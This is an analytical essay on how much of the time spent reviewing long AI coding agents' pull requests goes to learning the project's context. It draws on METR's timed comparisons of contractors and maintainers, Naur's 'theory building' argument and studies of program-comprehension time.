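# The cost of learning the project when reviewing long AI agent work

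## What a reviewer has to know before judging an agent's work

In code review, one programmer checks another's changes to a shared program before they go into use. AI coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code with little supervision, have begun to write many such changes. Their reviewers need to know both the project and the change. There is little direct measurement of how long it takes to learn the project, or of whether that learning takes up most of the review.

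A repository holds a project's code and the record of past changes to it. Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others review before anyone merges it. A maintainer looks after the repository and decides what goes in. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a review process in which reviewers inspect the changed lines and comment on them, the contributor answers and revises, and the reviewers eventually accept or reject the whole set. Teams do this to catch defects, but also to improve the code and spread knowledge of it.

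In an invented example, a company keeps its billing system in a repository of two million lines. One evening an engineer asks an agent to make failed payments retry without charging anyone twice. By morning the agent has opened a pull request that touches 60 files, with passing tests and a tidy summary. The reviewer has twelve years' experience, but she has never opened this repository and did not watch the agent work. She can read every line of the diff, which shows what the agent added and removed, but she can't tell from it whether the agent duplicated an existing retry mechanism or whether the team deliberately keeps such logic in a single module. She also can't tell why somebody made the old code stop retrying certain cards three years ago. That rule might be a leftover, or a contract with a bank might require it.

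A reviewer can ask a colleague about a change he wrote by hand, but an engineer who asked an agent for the change may know little more about it than the reviewer does. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) makes a similar point about outside contributions. It lists reconstructing the problem and checking the patch against the project's policies, but not typing code, as the demanding work in reviewing a large, plausible patch of unclear intent. This is an argument about where the effort goes, not a measurement of time. An agent may also have tried and dropped several designs, and the diff shows only the one it kept.

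### Task length in human time

"Many hours of work" can mean two things when an agent did the work. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. METR pays skilled people, called baseliners, to do each task while timed, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

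A time horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the page, so a task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent only a morning. Since May 2026, the page has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so time horizons can't reliably measure the longest agent work.

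Two features of METR's method limit how useful its time horizons are to a reviewer. METR builds its tasks to be self-contained, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. A program also scores every task, so no person has to read the agent's work and decide whether to accept it. A time horizon therefore doesn't measure how much work that decision would take.

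### What counts as context

Kwa and colleagues also give the most usable definition of what a newcomer lacks. They define context as "information that experienced employees use to complete a task" that is missing from the task description and that most outside experts do not have. Their example is a maintainer fixing a bug in a software package. She guesses at the cause from past bugs she remembers, and she knows the codebase well enough to find the fault quickly. She also knows her organisation's priorities, so she can choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

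The context cost is only the time an outsider, meaning a qualified person with no prior experience of the project, spends acquiring the context that the work requires. It excludes time spent recalling general expertise. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseliner attempts at tasks designed to need little context, and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). The baseliners were rusty on ordinary professional knowledge. An outsider will lose time both to recalling such knowledge and to learning the project, and a raw comparison with a maintainer does not separate the two.

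The context a reviewer needs includes how the code works, what the project's conventions are, and why people made the decisions they did. She can find these in different places.

A reviewer can learn how the code works by reading it, given time. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, observed ten experienced reviewers at work and concluded that reviewers understand a change by extending the mental picture they already have of the whole system. One participant, who approved every change to her project, moved through the code without stopping to think, which she attributed to her knowledge of the codebase. But she said that a completely new kind of change could take even her an hour.

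Conventions are harder, because a program can break one and still work. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, describes a case from Phoenix, an Arize AI repository. An agent had changed the documentation on evaluating tables of data, and a reviewer pointed out that the asynchronous version of a function was more commonly used and that the documentation should highlight it over the basic one. That version already existed in a file the pull request didn't touch, and nothing in the diff would have led an outsider to it. Farrag also cites earlier research which found that many coding conventions are unwritten and emerge as a codebase grows, so inferring them requires a view of the whole codebase.

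The reasons behind past decisions may not be in the repository at all.

### Naur's argument about reasons

The classic statement of that problem is the computer scientist Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads rather than the program text. In this sense of the word, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which piece of the world each part of the text corresponds to and why each part is the way it is, and can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that documentation could not fully convey this knowledge, because no set of rules can capture how a programmer recognizes such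 similarities.

His leading example is a review. Group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B had the annotated code and extensive written design discussion, and it submitted its proposals to A. In several major cases, B had ignored facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in its documentation. It proposed patches that would have wrecked that structure. Members of A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. About ten years on, the original design was still visible under the additions but no longer did any good.

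A reviewer from group B would probably have approved the patches quickly, and they might well have worked. A short review can mean that the reviewer had the context or that he never noticed he lacked it, and you can't tell which from the review time alone.

Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible" and said new programmers have to work closely with people who already have it. His argument suggests that a program that an agent wrote and nobody studied was never quite alive. Programmers now discuss this condition as comprehension debt, the gap between the code a project contains and the code some person understands.

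Naur's essay rests on two cases, the compiler and a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, which he knew at first hand or from people involved, and he timed nothing. He also conceded that a team reviving a program would usually have some knowledge of the old theory, though he called revival costly and risky even then. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) replies directly to Naur and claims the opposite: coding agents keep nothing in mind between sessions, so the theory has to be kept outside any mind, chiefly in the code, where people and machines can inspect and check it. This is a good argument for writing more down, but it does not establish that projects have done so, and group B had trouble with a design that the documentation did discuss. The safer reading of Naur is that some context is hard to get from text, and that some of it may be impossible to recover once the people have gone.

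### An accounting of review time

A simple formula keeps the quantities apart:

T = K(1 − f) + r

T is the total time a reviewer spends on a change. K is the number of hours it would take to build the needed context from nothing. Familiarity, f, is the share of that context the reviewer already has when she starts, from 0 for a complete outsider to 1 for someone who has all of it. Judging time, r, is how long the review takes once she has the context. It includes reading the new code, which even a maintainer has not seen before. The term K(1 − f) is the context cost.

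Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning the project's context from scratch takes K = 6 hours, and that two reviewers then each need r = 2 hours to read the same pull request with the same care. An outsider who knows none of the context (f = 0) needs 6 + 2 = 8 hours and spends 75% of them on context. A reviewer who already knows 90% of it (f = 0.9) needs 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 hours and spends 23% of them on context.

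The formula can also be used to estimate the context share by comparing two people. If an outsider takes R times as long as someone with full familiarity, and both spend the same time judging, then context accounts for 1 − 1/R of the outsider's time, so a ratio of 2 means half. In the invented example the ratio is 8/2 = 4, which gives 75% again. Comparing the outsider with the reviewer at f = 0.9 instead gives a ratio of about 3.1 and an estimate of 68%, so the estimate is a little low when the insider isn't fully familiar with the project.

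Real reviews divide roughly this way. For *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) sat beside ten developers at one company during 34 real reviews and asked them to think aloud. The reviewers began with an orientation phase, in which they established the setting and purpose of the change, and then moved to an analytical phase, in which they worked to understand and assess it. Orientation made up 27% of the coded segments of speech. That figure is weak evidence about an outsider facing a many-hour change, because the reviewers already knew their projects, the average review lasted 19 minutes, and orientation included choosing which review to pick up. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues saw 23 of their 25 reviews begin with context building. In the other two, the reviewers already had the context. Several participants kept this phase short by agreeing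 on the solution with the author beforehand, which in effect raises f before the review starts.

The formula simplifies in several ways. Familiarity depends on both the person and the change, as the participant who needed an hour for unfamiliar kinds of change shows. A maintainer may also judge faster than an outsider who has learned the context, in which case r differs between them and the comparison overstates the effort of learning it. If the reasons for a decision have been lost, K may have no finite value. Reviewers can also choose not to learn the context. One participant in the same study said that he trusts the automated tests when a pull request is really big.

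### Three claims to test separately

People who worry about how long it takes to review agents' work tend to treat three claims as one: that outsiders need a lot of time to learn the project, that this learning takes up most of their review time, and that it takes longer as the project grows. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

K has to be measured in hours to tell whether it is large for outsiders. The most direct evidence comes from timing outsiders and maintainers on the same work, as METR did on a handful of its own issues. Records of ramp-up time, the time from joining a project to reaching a stated level of productivity, are less direct evidence, because a new employee learns a whole job while a reviewer needs to learn only what one change requires. Auditors in their first year with a client are in a similar position to outside reviewers, since they must learn about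 the organisation before they can judge its accounts.

Context takes up most of an outsider's review only if K exceeds r, so a large K is not enough. If the billing change took 20 hours to judge after 6 hours of learning the context, context would be 23% of the total, and long agent runs may well produce changes of that sort. Testing this requires an estimate of how reviewers divide their time, either from observing them or from the ratio of an outsider's review time to an insider's. Studies of developers' working days help estimate how much time goes to understanding compared with other work, though many of the people in them already know their projects. Surveys and records of people reviewing agents' pull requests are more closely related, but a reviewer's report that a change was hard to follow does not show how the hours were divided.

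Showing that K grows with the project requires evidence from codebases of different sizes. The main rival explanation is that K grows with the change's footprint, the files, lines and modules that the change touches or depends on. If so, the billing reviewer would need the same 6 hours in a repository a tenth the size, provided the 60 files and everything they rely on stayed the same. Those would often differ, because more code can depend on any given part of a larger codebase, and the footprint of a similar request may grow with the repository. Comparisons between large and small projects therefore have to hold the change constant to distinguish the two explanations. Farrag counts how often reviewers' comments name existing code outside the change and relates that count to repository size. This can show that reviewers use more outside knowledge in larger projects, but not how long they took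 to acquire it.

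## Timed comparisons of outsiders and maintainers

METR timed outsiders and maintainers on the same work in a small side experiment, which Kwa and colleagues describe in an appendix to their paper on time horizons. They wanted to see whether their results on self-contained test tasks would hold for real work, so they took five recent issues (written requests to fix or change something in a program) that staff had to resolve anyway in one of METR's own repositories. They timed both the work itself and the scoring of solutions written by AI models. Scoring is much closer to review, but the paper gives only average times for it, and those are hard to interpret without the times for the work.

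### Six pieces of work from one repository

The researchers split one issue that contained two unrelated requests, making six pieces of work. The repository held code for analysing and plotting test results. Issue 1 was an error message from a plotting step that had failed because a file or folder was missing. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten Python files. Issue 8 had a short title about reweighting and a single sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain a result is by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. To act on that sentence, a programmer also has to know that this project gives its runs different weights, find where it does so, and work out what the weights should be after resampling.

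METR recorded how long maintainers took to resolve the issues and had outside contractors from its pool of baseliners attempt the same issues. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) also made several attempts at each issue. Maintainers then scored the solutions by hand, as if they were reviewing pull requests. A solution got 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it was mergeable despite small flaws, and 1 if it was mergeable as it stood.

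| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Baseliner (minutes) | Baseliner's score | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16.2 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| 9, part 1 | 235 | no time | – | – | – |
| 9, part 2 | 5 | 69 | 1 | 13.8 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | no time | – | – | – |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published times. The paper also reports the ratios, giving the lowest as roughly 5.5 and summarizing the range as 5 to 18 times. It doesn't report the extra minutes, which vary much less. The largest ratio is more than three times the smallest, while the largest number of extra minutes is about one and a half times the smallest.

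The baseliner on the second part of Issue 9 worked on a slight variant of the task, so the two times for that part aren't exactly comparable. Two of the solutions also didn't get a full score. A maintainer could have merged the one for Issue 11, but the contractor on Issue 8 stopped after 113 minutes with work that still needed changes, so a finished version would have taken longer. Two pieces of work have no baseliner time, including the only long one, which took a maintainer almost four hours.

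### An entry cost or a slower pace

An outsider can take longer than a maintainer because he has to learn the project first, or because he does every part of the job more slowly. Learning the project would add roughly the same number of minutes to a short issue as to a long one, while a slower pace would add four times as many minutes to a job four times as long.

The figures fit a fixed amount of extra time to learn the project better than a constant multiple of the maintainers' time. On the three issues that took maintainers 5 minutes, the baseliners averaged 81 minutes, which is 76 minutes more, or 16.2 times as long. Issue 8 took maintainers 20 minutes, so it would have taken the baseliners 96 minutes with the same extra time, or 324 with the same multiple. It took them 113. The figures also fit a combination of the two, with about 70 minutes to learn the project and then 2.1 minutes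 for every minute a maintainer would need. This fit is exact, as it must be with only two different maintainer times.

The unfinished solution to Issue 8 weakens this reading, but probably not enough to make a constant multiplier plausible. The contractor would have needed another three and a half hours to reach 324 minutes, which is a lot for changes that count as minor on the scoring scale.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere in the paper. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its contractors attempt six of them. Four were estimated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two were estimated at one to four hours and took between two and three hours each. The paper converts the estimates to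 midpoints of 3.9 and 120 minutes and gives average times of 32.9 and 131.6 minutes. The contractors therefore took more than eight times as long as estimated on the short issues, but only about 10% longer on the long ones. The comparison uses estimates rather than maintainers' recorded times, and 3.9 minutes is a rather artificial midpoint, but three of the four short issues took longer than even the 15-minute upper limit.

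Those four times also show how unreliable a single timing is, since the longest was ten times the shortest on issues of supposedly similar size. The table for METR's own repository has only one baseliner time per issue. The maintainers' times in that table are so short that subtracting them hardly changes anything, so the near-constant extra time mostly means that all four contractors took between one and two hours. The figures would look the same if contractors tended to stop at about that point regardless of the issue.

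A baseliner time for the 235-minute piece of work could have shown whether outsiders need a fixed amount of extra time or a multiple of the maintainer's time. An outsider would take about 311 minutes if learning the project adds a fixed 76 minutes, and about 63 hours if the maintainer's time is multiplied by 16.2. There is no baseliner time for that work, so the only evidence for a fixed addition is one 20-minute issue and a few estimates.

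If that case is right, an outsider who needs 76 minutes to learn a repository spends 88% of his review on context when the change takes another 10 minutes to judge, but only 30% when it takes another three hours. This assumes that longer changes don't require him to know more of the project. People who have discussed METR's figures also expect the gap between engineers with and without context to shrink as tasks get longer. In a thread about *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, the post's author agreed, but still wanted to discount METR's times substantially for tasks of around an hour.

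### Time spent scoring solutions

Kwa and colleagues timed the scoring because a model saves money only if running it and checking its work cost less than having a maintainer do the job. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes to score one attempt by a model at one issue, and maintainers took 3.5. Easier issues were generally much quicker to score, and scoring always took less time than doing the work.

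If both groups judge equally fast once they have the context, then contractors spend their 4.5 extra minutes getting that context, which is 4.5/8, or about 56%, of their scoring time. This share is calculated from two published averages, and Kwa and colleagues don't draw the conclusion themselves. It is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the claim, and it supports the claim only narrowly. If a contractor who knew the project well still needed 4 minutes per run instead of the maintainers' 3.5, the share would be exactly half.

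Averaging over runs probably hides that context takes up a much larger share of the first review. The models made 107 attempts, between 15 and 31 at each piece of work, and someone who scores 15 solutions to the same issue only has to learn about the issue once. Suppose one contractor scored all 15 and, apart from learning the context, was as fast as a maintainer. The contractor would need 15 × 4.5 = 67.5 minutes more than the maintainer in total. If all of that went into the first solution, it would take 71 minutes, 95% of them for context, and each of the others would take 3.5 minutes. The 67.5 minutes also fall within the 64 to 93 extra minutes that baseliners needed to do the work, but that may be a coincidence, because the paper doesn't say how many runs each contractor scored or how long the first ones took.

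The contractors also did a worse job in their 8 minutes. Their scores correlated with each other at only 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers. Squared, those figures mean roughly that one contractor's scores account for 25–36% of the variation in another's, and one maintainer's for 77–83%. Maintainers could agree with each other and still be wrong, but they decide what goes into the repository, so a contractor who can't predict their verdict hasn't learned what a reviewer of that project needs to know.

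This matters for the 56%, because the two times are comparable only if both groups judged equally well. To match the maintainers, the contractors would presumably have had to learn more about what the project needed, which would have raised both their total time and the share they spent on context. Like the compiler programmers in Naur's example, some of them may not have noticed that anything was missing.

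The solutions were unlike the work a reviewer would get from a good agent today. Judging by the paper's average scores, at least 80 of the 107 runs scored 0, including every run on three of the six tasks. The scorers were therefore mostly rejecting failed attempts at small tasks. A reviewer can reject a solution after finding one fatal fault, but has to be satisfied with all of a large change before approving it. That takes more judging time, and it may also take more context, since the reviewer has to know about every part of the project that the change could break.

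Even so, the scoring times suggest that small reviews are poorly suited to outsiders. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes to score a piece of work, while maintainers resolved half the pieces from scratch within 5 minutes each. The comparison is a little unfair because the easy pieces took less than the average time to score, but a team would still save very little time by asking an outsider to check a fix that one of its own members could write in 5 minutes.

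### Skill, tools and search

Some of the contractors' extra time went to general knowledge rather than to learning METR's project. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, and give as examples "what is DVC?" (Data Version Control, a tool for tracking data files and rerunning the steps of an analysis) and "what is bootstrapping again?" This time isn't part of the context cost, and a team can avoid it by choosing outside reviewers who already know its tools.

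The AI models' results are rough evidence that the baseliners had more to learn than tools and techniques. According to Kwa and colleagues, the models consistently knew the tools and techniques that the baseliners lacked, but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. They failed all of about 30 attempts at Issue 11, which consisted of writing comments and took maintainers less than five minutes. Newer models might well manage it. But ignorance of the tools doesn't explain those failures, so it probably doesn't fully explain why a contractor spent 93 minutes on the same issue.

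METR's staff may also have been faster programmers than the baseliners, although the baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR offered baseliners $100 an hour plus bonuses and judged applicants on a sample task rather than their credentials, according to its recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, but one of the paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster. To separate the effect of skill from that of knowing the project, METR would have to time its staff and its contractors on a project that was new to both, and it has published no such comparison.

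The pool worked mostly on HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of these tasks, which take from one minute to 30 hours. Baseliners worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens and audio. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They acknowledge that the payments gave people a reason to guess quickly or to give up and move on to a more profitable task, and that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. If the same terms applied to the internal issues, the contractors who found the project hardest to learn would have been the most likely to drop out, and the table would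 understate the extra minutes.

The recordings help rule out another explanation, that the contractors lost their time to the mechanics of the test. In the 50 recordings that the researchers annotated, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25–75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That comes to at most about 11 minutes (75% of 15). A similar overhead on the internal issues would account for only a small part of the 64 to 93 extra minutes. These 50 recordings come from the low-context tasks, however. An annotated recording of a contractor working on an internal issue would be better evidence, because it would show how long he spent reading the project's code and how long he spent looking up DVC.

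Another of the paper's experiments suggests how much time people can lose by not knowing where things are. In one HCAST task, people search nested folders of research documents for a fact, such as how many tasks the best agent completed according to a certain report. METR replaced the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones like "final", and removed the report's name from the question. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, although the documents and the answer stayed the same. This was only one task, and METR changed the names and the question together, so it's unclear which change caused the increase. Still, an outsider to a badly organised repository can evidently lose half an hour finding a file that a maintainer would already know.

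### Tasks that reward onboarding

Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher, used the internal issues in a long comment on METR's paper. He was writing about the future of AI agents, not code review, but his argument depends on how the contractors spent their extra time. He distinguishes tasks by how much a person benefits from onboarding, the time new staff spend learning a project before they are useful on it. The benefit is small on METR's usual test tasks, which METR designed that way, and large on the internal issues. Given the small sample, Albanie uses a difference of about 10 times as a rule of thumb for the benefit of knowing a codebase and its surroundings deeply.

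He attributes that difference mainly to when people learn the project. Maintainers have already spent time learning the code, the discussions, the past issues and the tools, and that time is spread over all their later tasks. Contractors have to do this learning during the timed task. He adds that there are other effects too, such as METR presumably having selected its employees partly for their ability at this kind of task.

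He also says that models can take in text far faster than people, but that agents don't usually get the chat threads, emails, plans and old issues that a new employee sees. Once they do, he expects them to gain most of the benefit that people get from onboarding. Since many valuable long tasks reward onboarding, he predicted that time horizons would rise faster than METR's original trend. A faster rise would not show that his account of the contractors was right, because models can improve for many other reasons.

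Albanie's explanation is persuasive, but it is hard to reconcile with a multiplier of 10. If maintainers are faster only because they have already learned the project, an outsider has to learn it only once, and the ratio should fall on longer tasks and on each further task in the same repository. A multiplier of 10 would then fit issues that take a maintainer 5 to 20 minutes, but would greatly exaggerate the gap on a week's work. Albanie could reply that longer tasks tend to need more context, which is also part of his argument. A contractor who fixes one plotting step needs to understand that step and perhaps the one before it, whereas one who redesigns the whole analysis needs to understand most of the repository. Timings on longer tasks would be needed to show whether learning time grows as fast as working time. Albanie calls for a detailed study that compares people's onboarding time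 with the time they then spend on the task.

METR compares its baseliners to new hires, and it now also says that its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would take. Joel Becker, who led the baselining, also distinguished an expert who is new to a task from someone who knows the work well, according to a summary of his talk on the website of AI Engineer, a conference for software engineers.

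*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, by the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, argues that most software development depends on context, so METR should write tasks that need as much context as ordinary jobs do and time people who already have it. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to predict when AI will take over programming jobs. But timing only people who already know a project wouldn't measure how much time learning it adds, because there would be no newcomers to compare them with.

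### Attempts at newer timings

No later experiment seems to have timed outsiders and maintainers on the same work. METR's trial of how AI tools affect developers' speed included only insiders, who averaged five years' experience and 1,500 commits (saved changes) on their repositories, according to a summary table that Simon Willison reproduces. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers recorded how long each review took and estimated how long they would need to write the change from scratch, but the study included no outsiders and its write-up gives neither set of times.

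Timing developers has also become harder. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers had become much more likely to turn down a study because they didn't want to work without AI, and that its measurements of time per task were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks affected who took part. Anyone repeating the comparison of contractors and maintainers would have trouble both recruiting developers to work without AI and timing those who run several agents. A contractor with an AI assistant can find out what DVC is in seconds, so a comparison without AI would overstate how much time an outsider now loses to unfamiliar tools. If AI is allowed, the contractor may have other agents running while he reads the code, and it is no longer clear how much of that time he spent learning the project.

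## How much of a working day developers spend understanding code

Developers are commonly said to spend half their time or more understanding code, though the figures vary a great deal with what researchers count as understanding. If most of that time went to learning the project, an outsider might spend most of a review learning it too. But the well-known figures date from before coding agents, and they describe people who were changing code, not reviewing it. Most of those people already knew their projects.

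### Where "about half" comes from

The usual sources on how much time programmers spend understanding code are a report by Fjeldstad and Hamlen and Corbi's 1989 article in the *IBM Systems Journal*. According to both, understanding takes up more than half of the time programmers spend on maintenance, which is work on software already in use. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) call this evidence anecdotal in *Measuring program comprehension*. They also cite a controlled experiment by Ko and colleagues, in which ten people working on set tasks spent only about 35% of their time on understanding.

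Later writers often shorten the claim to half of a developer's time, but it covers only time spent on maintenance. If a developer spends half the day on maintenance and half of that time understanding programs, that understanding takes up only a quarter of the day.

### Pauses in the editor

In *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, Minelli, Mocci and Lanza (2015) recorded eighteen programmers working on their own projects in Pharo, a Smalltalk programming environment. The recorder logged keystrokes, mouse movements and window changes, and dropped any inactive stretch longer than five minutes. In the roughly 200 hours that remained, the programmers spent about 70% of their time understanding code and about 5% editing it.

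A recorder can't detect understanding, so the researchers had to infer it. They counted every pause of more than one second between bursts of typing or mouse activity. They also counted time spent inspecting the objects in a running program, and time when the mouse moved without a click, which they took as a sign of reading. The pauses account for almost the whole result, as sums from the published breakdown show:

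| What counts as understanding | Share of recorded time |
|---|---|
| Inspecting objects and moving the mouse without clicking | 4.3% |
| The same, plus pauses of more than one second | 69.9% |
| The same, plus navigating and searching the code | 73.4% |
| The same, plus time outside the editor | 81.3% |

Minelli and colleagues reported the second of these figures. Their findings held with other cut-offs between 0.15 and 1.5 seconds, so the exact length matters less than the decision to count pauses at all. A programmer who stops typing may be working out what the old code does, but may also be planning the next line or looking at a phone. The researchers acknowledged that some pauses could be distractions like the phone, and that some of the time outside the editor, which they hadn't counted, probably went on reading documentation. They believed that these two errors roughly cancelled out,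 but had not yet checked this by observing people at work.

The sample was also narrow, with three doctoral students supplying 86% of the hours. Two of them spent about 75% of their time on understanding by this measure, and the third spent 53%. All three were working on their own projects, so they presumably had little left to learn about why the code was written as it was. If so, most of the 70% of their time that they spent on understanding can't have gone to learning the project's context.

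Developers may have spent some of this time recovering context they had lost. Sessions in which they left the editor more often also contained more understanding time (a correlation of 0.63), and Minelli and colleagues suggest that people need time to find their place again after an interruption. However, a longer session will have more interruptions and more understanding time anyway.

### Two weeks at two outsourcing companies

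Xia and colleagues extended the method to professional developers and tracked their use of web browsers and document editors as well as code editors. They followed 78 developers for two weeks at Insigma Global Service and Hengtian, two Chinese outsourcing companies, on seven projects of 300,000 to 11 million lines. They excluded visits to shopping, news and games sites. Over 3,148 working hours, the developers spent about 58% of their time understanding code.

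Part of the gap between 58% and 70% may come from how the two studies treated breaks. Xia and colleagues also counted pauses of between one second and five minutes as understanding. Minelli and colleagues discarded longer gaps, while Xia and colleagues counted gaps of up to an hour as working time but not as understanding. Suppose a developer spends 42 minutes on understanding and 18 minutes on other work, then takes a 12-minute break. Understanding takes 42/60 = 70% of the time if the break is discarded, and 42/72 = 58% if it counts as working time. These numbers are invented to match the published results, and the studies differed in other ways too, but a 12-minute break for every hour of work would be enough to explain the whole gap.

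Counting navigation as understanding makes a larger difference. Xia and colleagues counted clicking through lists of files, scrolling and using search engines separately from understanding. Glamorous Toolkit's *Developers spend most of their time figuring systems out*, part of the online book for a programming environment, points out that navigation took a further 24% in their results, which would bring the total to 82%. Navigation took less than 4% in the Pharo recordings, so the two studies evidently categorised similar behaviour differently. An outsider who doesn't know where anything is spends part of his time learning the project on this kind of searching, so leaving it out would understate that time.

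No standard definition can settle which figure is right, because researchers have never agreed on what understanding code means (Wyrich, 2023, *Source Code Comprehension*). Wyrich adds that few studies have compared common measures of understanding, and that most of those found the measures don't correlate with each other.

The 58% is a share of recorded time, which averaged only about 40 hours per developer over ten working days, so developers spent roughly two hours and 20 minutes a day on understanding code. The researchers excluded meetings, where developers may well learn the reasons behind past decisions from colleagues.

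Senior developers spent a significantly smaller share of their time understanding code than junior developers did. Seniors may already have known more of the context, but the study classified people by years in the profession, not by time on the project. They may also read code faster, know the programming language better or get different work. Developers on projects in maintenance spent a larger share of their time on understanding than those on projects still in development. This may be because inherited code takes more learning, but with only seven projects, other differences between them could explain it.

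Xia and colleagues excluded the developer who most resembled an outside reviewer. He had just joined his team and worked 96 hours in the two weeks, more than two and a half times the median of 37.4, because he was trying to become familiar with the project. They removed his data as noise, which was reasonable for a study of ordinary work, but the 58% figure therefore leaves out the study's clearest case of someone learning a new project.

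### Small changes to unfamiliar programs

*Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (Wilson, Senin and colleagues, 2019) reports timings from seventeen graduate students working on code they had never seen. Each student made one change to the text editor jEdit (about 100,000 lines) and one to the reference manager JabRef (about 78,000 lines). A typical request was to add timestamps to every message in jEdit's activity log. The students made the first change however they liked. Before the second, they learned a step-by-step method for finding the relevant code and working out what else a change would affect, and they received JRipples, a tool that supports the method.

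Across the 34 changes, the median share of time spent on understanding was 50%, close to Corbi's estimate, and individual shares ranged from 19% to 97%. These students had far more to learn about their programs than most of the developers at the two outsourcing companies, who spent 58% of their time on understanding. If the share were a good measure of the time needed to learn a project, the students' figure should have been much higher. This comparison is weak evidence because the two studies measured understanding so differently, but it is a good reason not to treat either percentage as an estimate of the time an outsider needs to learn a project.

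The hours the students spent on understanding are more useful than the shares of their time. Half of them needed at least five hours to understand enough of the program to make the first change. One spent 16 hours on understanding and another 16 on writing the code, the most the study allowed for each. Another finished everything in 40 minutes after what Wilson and colleagues call a lucky insight. For the second change, the median time spent on understanding fell to an hour and 40 minutes. The students' logs suggest it fell because they had spent a lot of time in the first round studying code that had nothing to do with the change.

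Every student worked first without the method and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although each switched to a different program. The students also had no more than 18 months' experience of Java, the language of both programs, and must have spent some of their time on the language. A professional would therefore probably need less than five hours to learn the context for such a small change. The drop to an hour and 40 minutes suggests that the time needed to learn the context depends partly on how well people search, even in programs of similar size.

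### From writing code to reviewing it

None of these shares applies to review, because a reviewer writes very little. Xia and colleagues' tracker would count almost all of a two-hour review as understanding or navigation, whether the reviewer was a maintainer reading the new code or an outsider trying to work out what the old code was for. It wouldn't separate time spent learning the project from time spent judging the work, a split someone could at least estimate from METR's scoring times.

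Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* that understanding the change was reviewers' main difficulty. In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella and colleagues (2018) studied what reviewers ask for, including the reasons for a change and whether a different solution would be better. Neither study measured how reviewers divided their time.

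### Experienced maintainers with early AI tools

METR's trial of AI tools came closer to measuring how long people take to check AI's work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks from repositories they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

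Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys that ask reviewers how long they spent learning the context could be wrong by a similar margin.

The researchers also labelled what developers were doing in their screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds. In 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all of them said they had to modify it.

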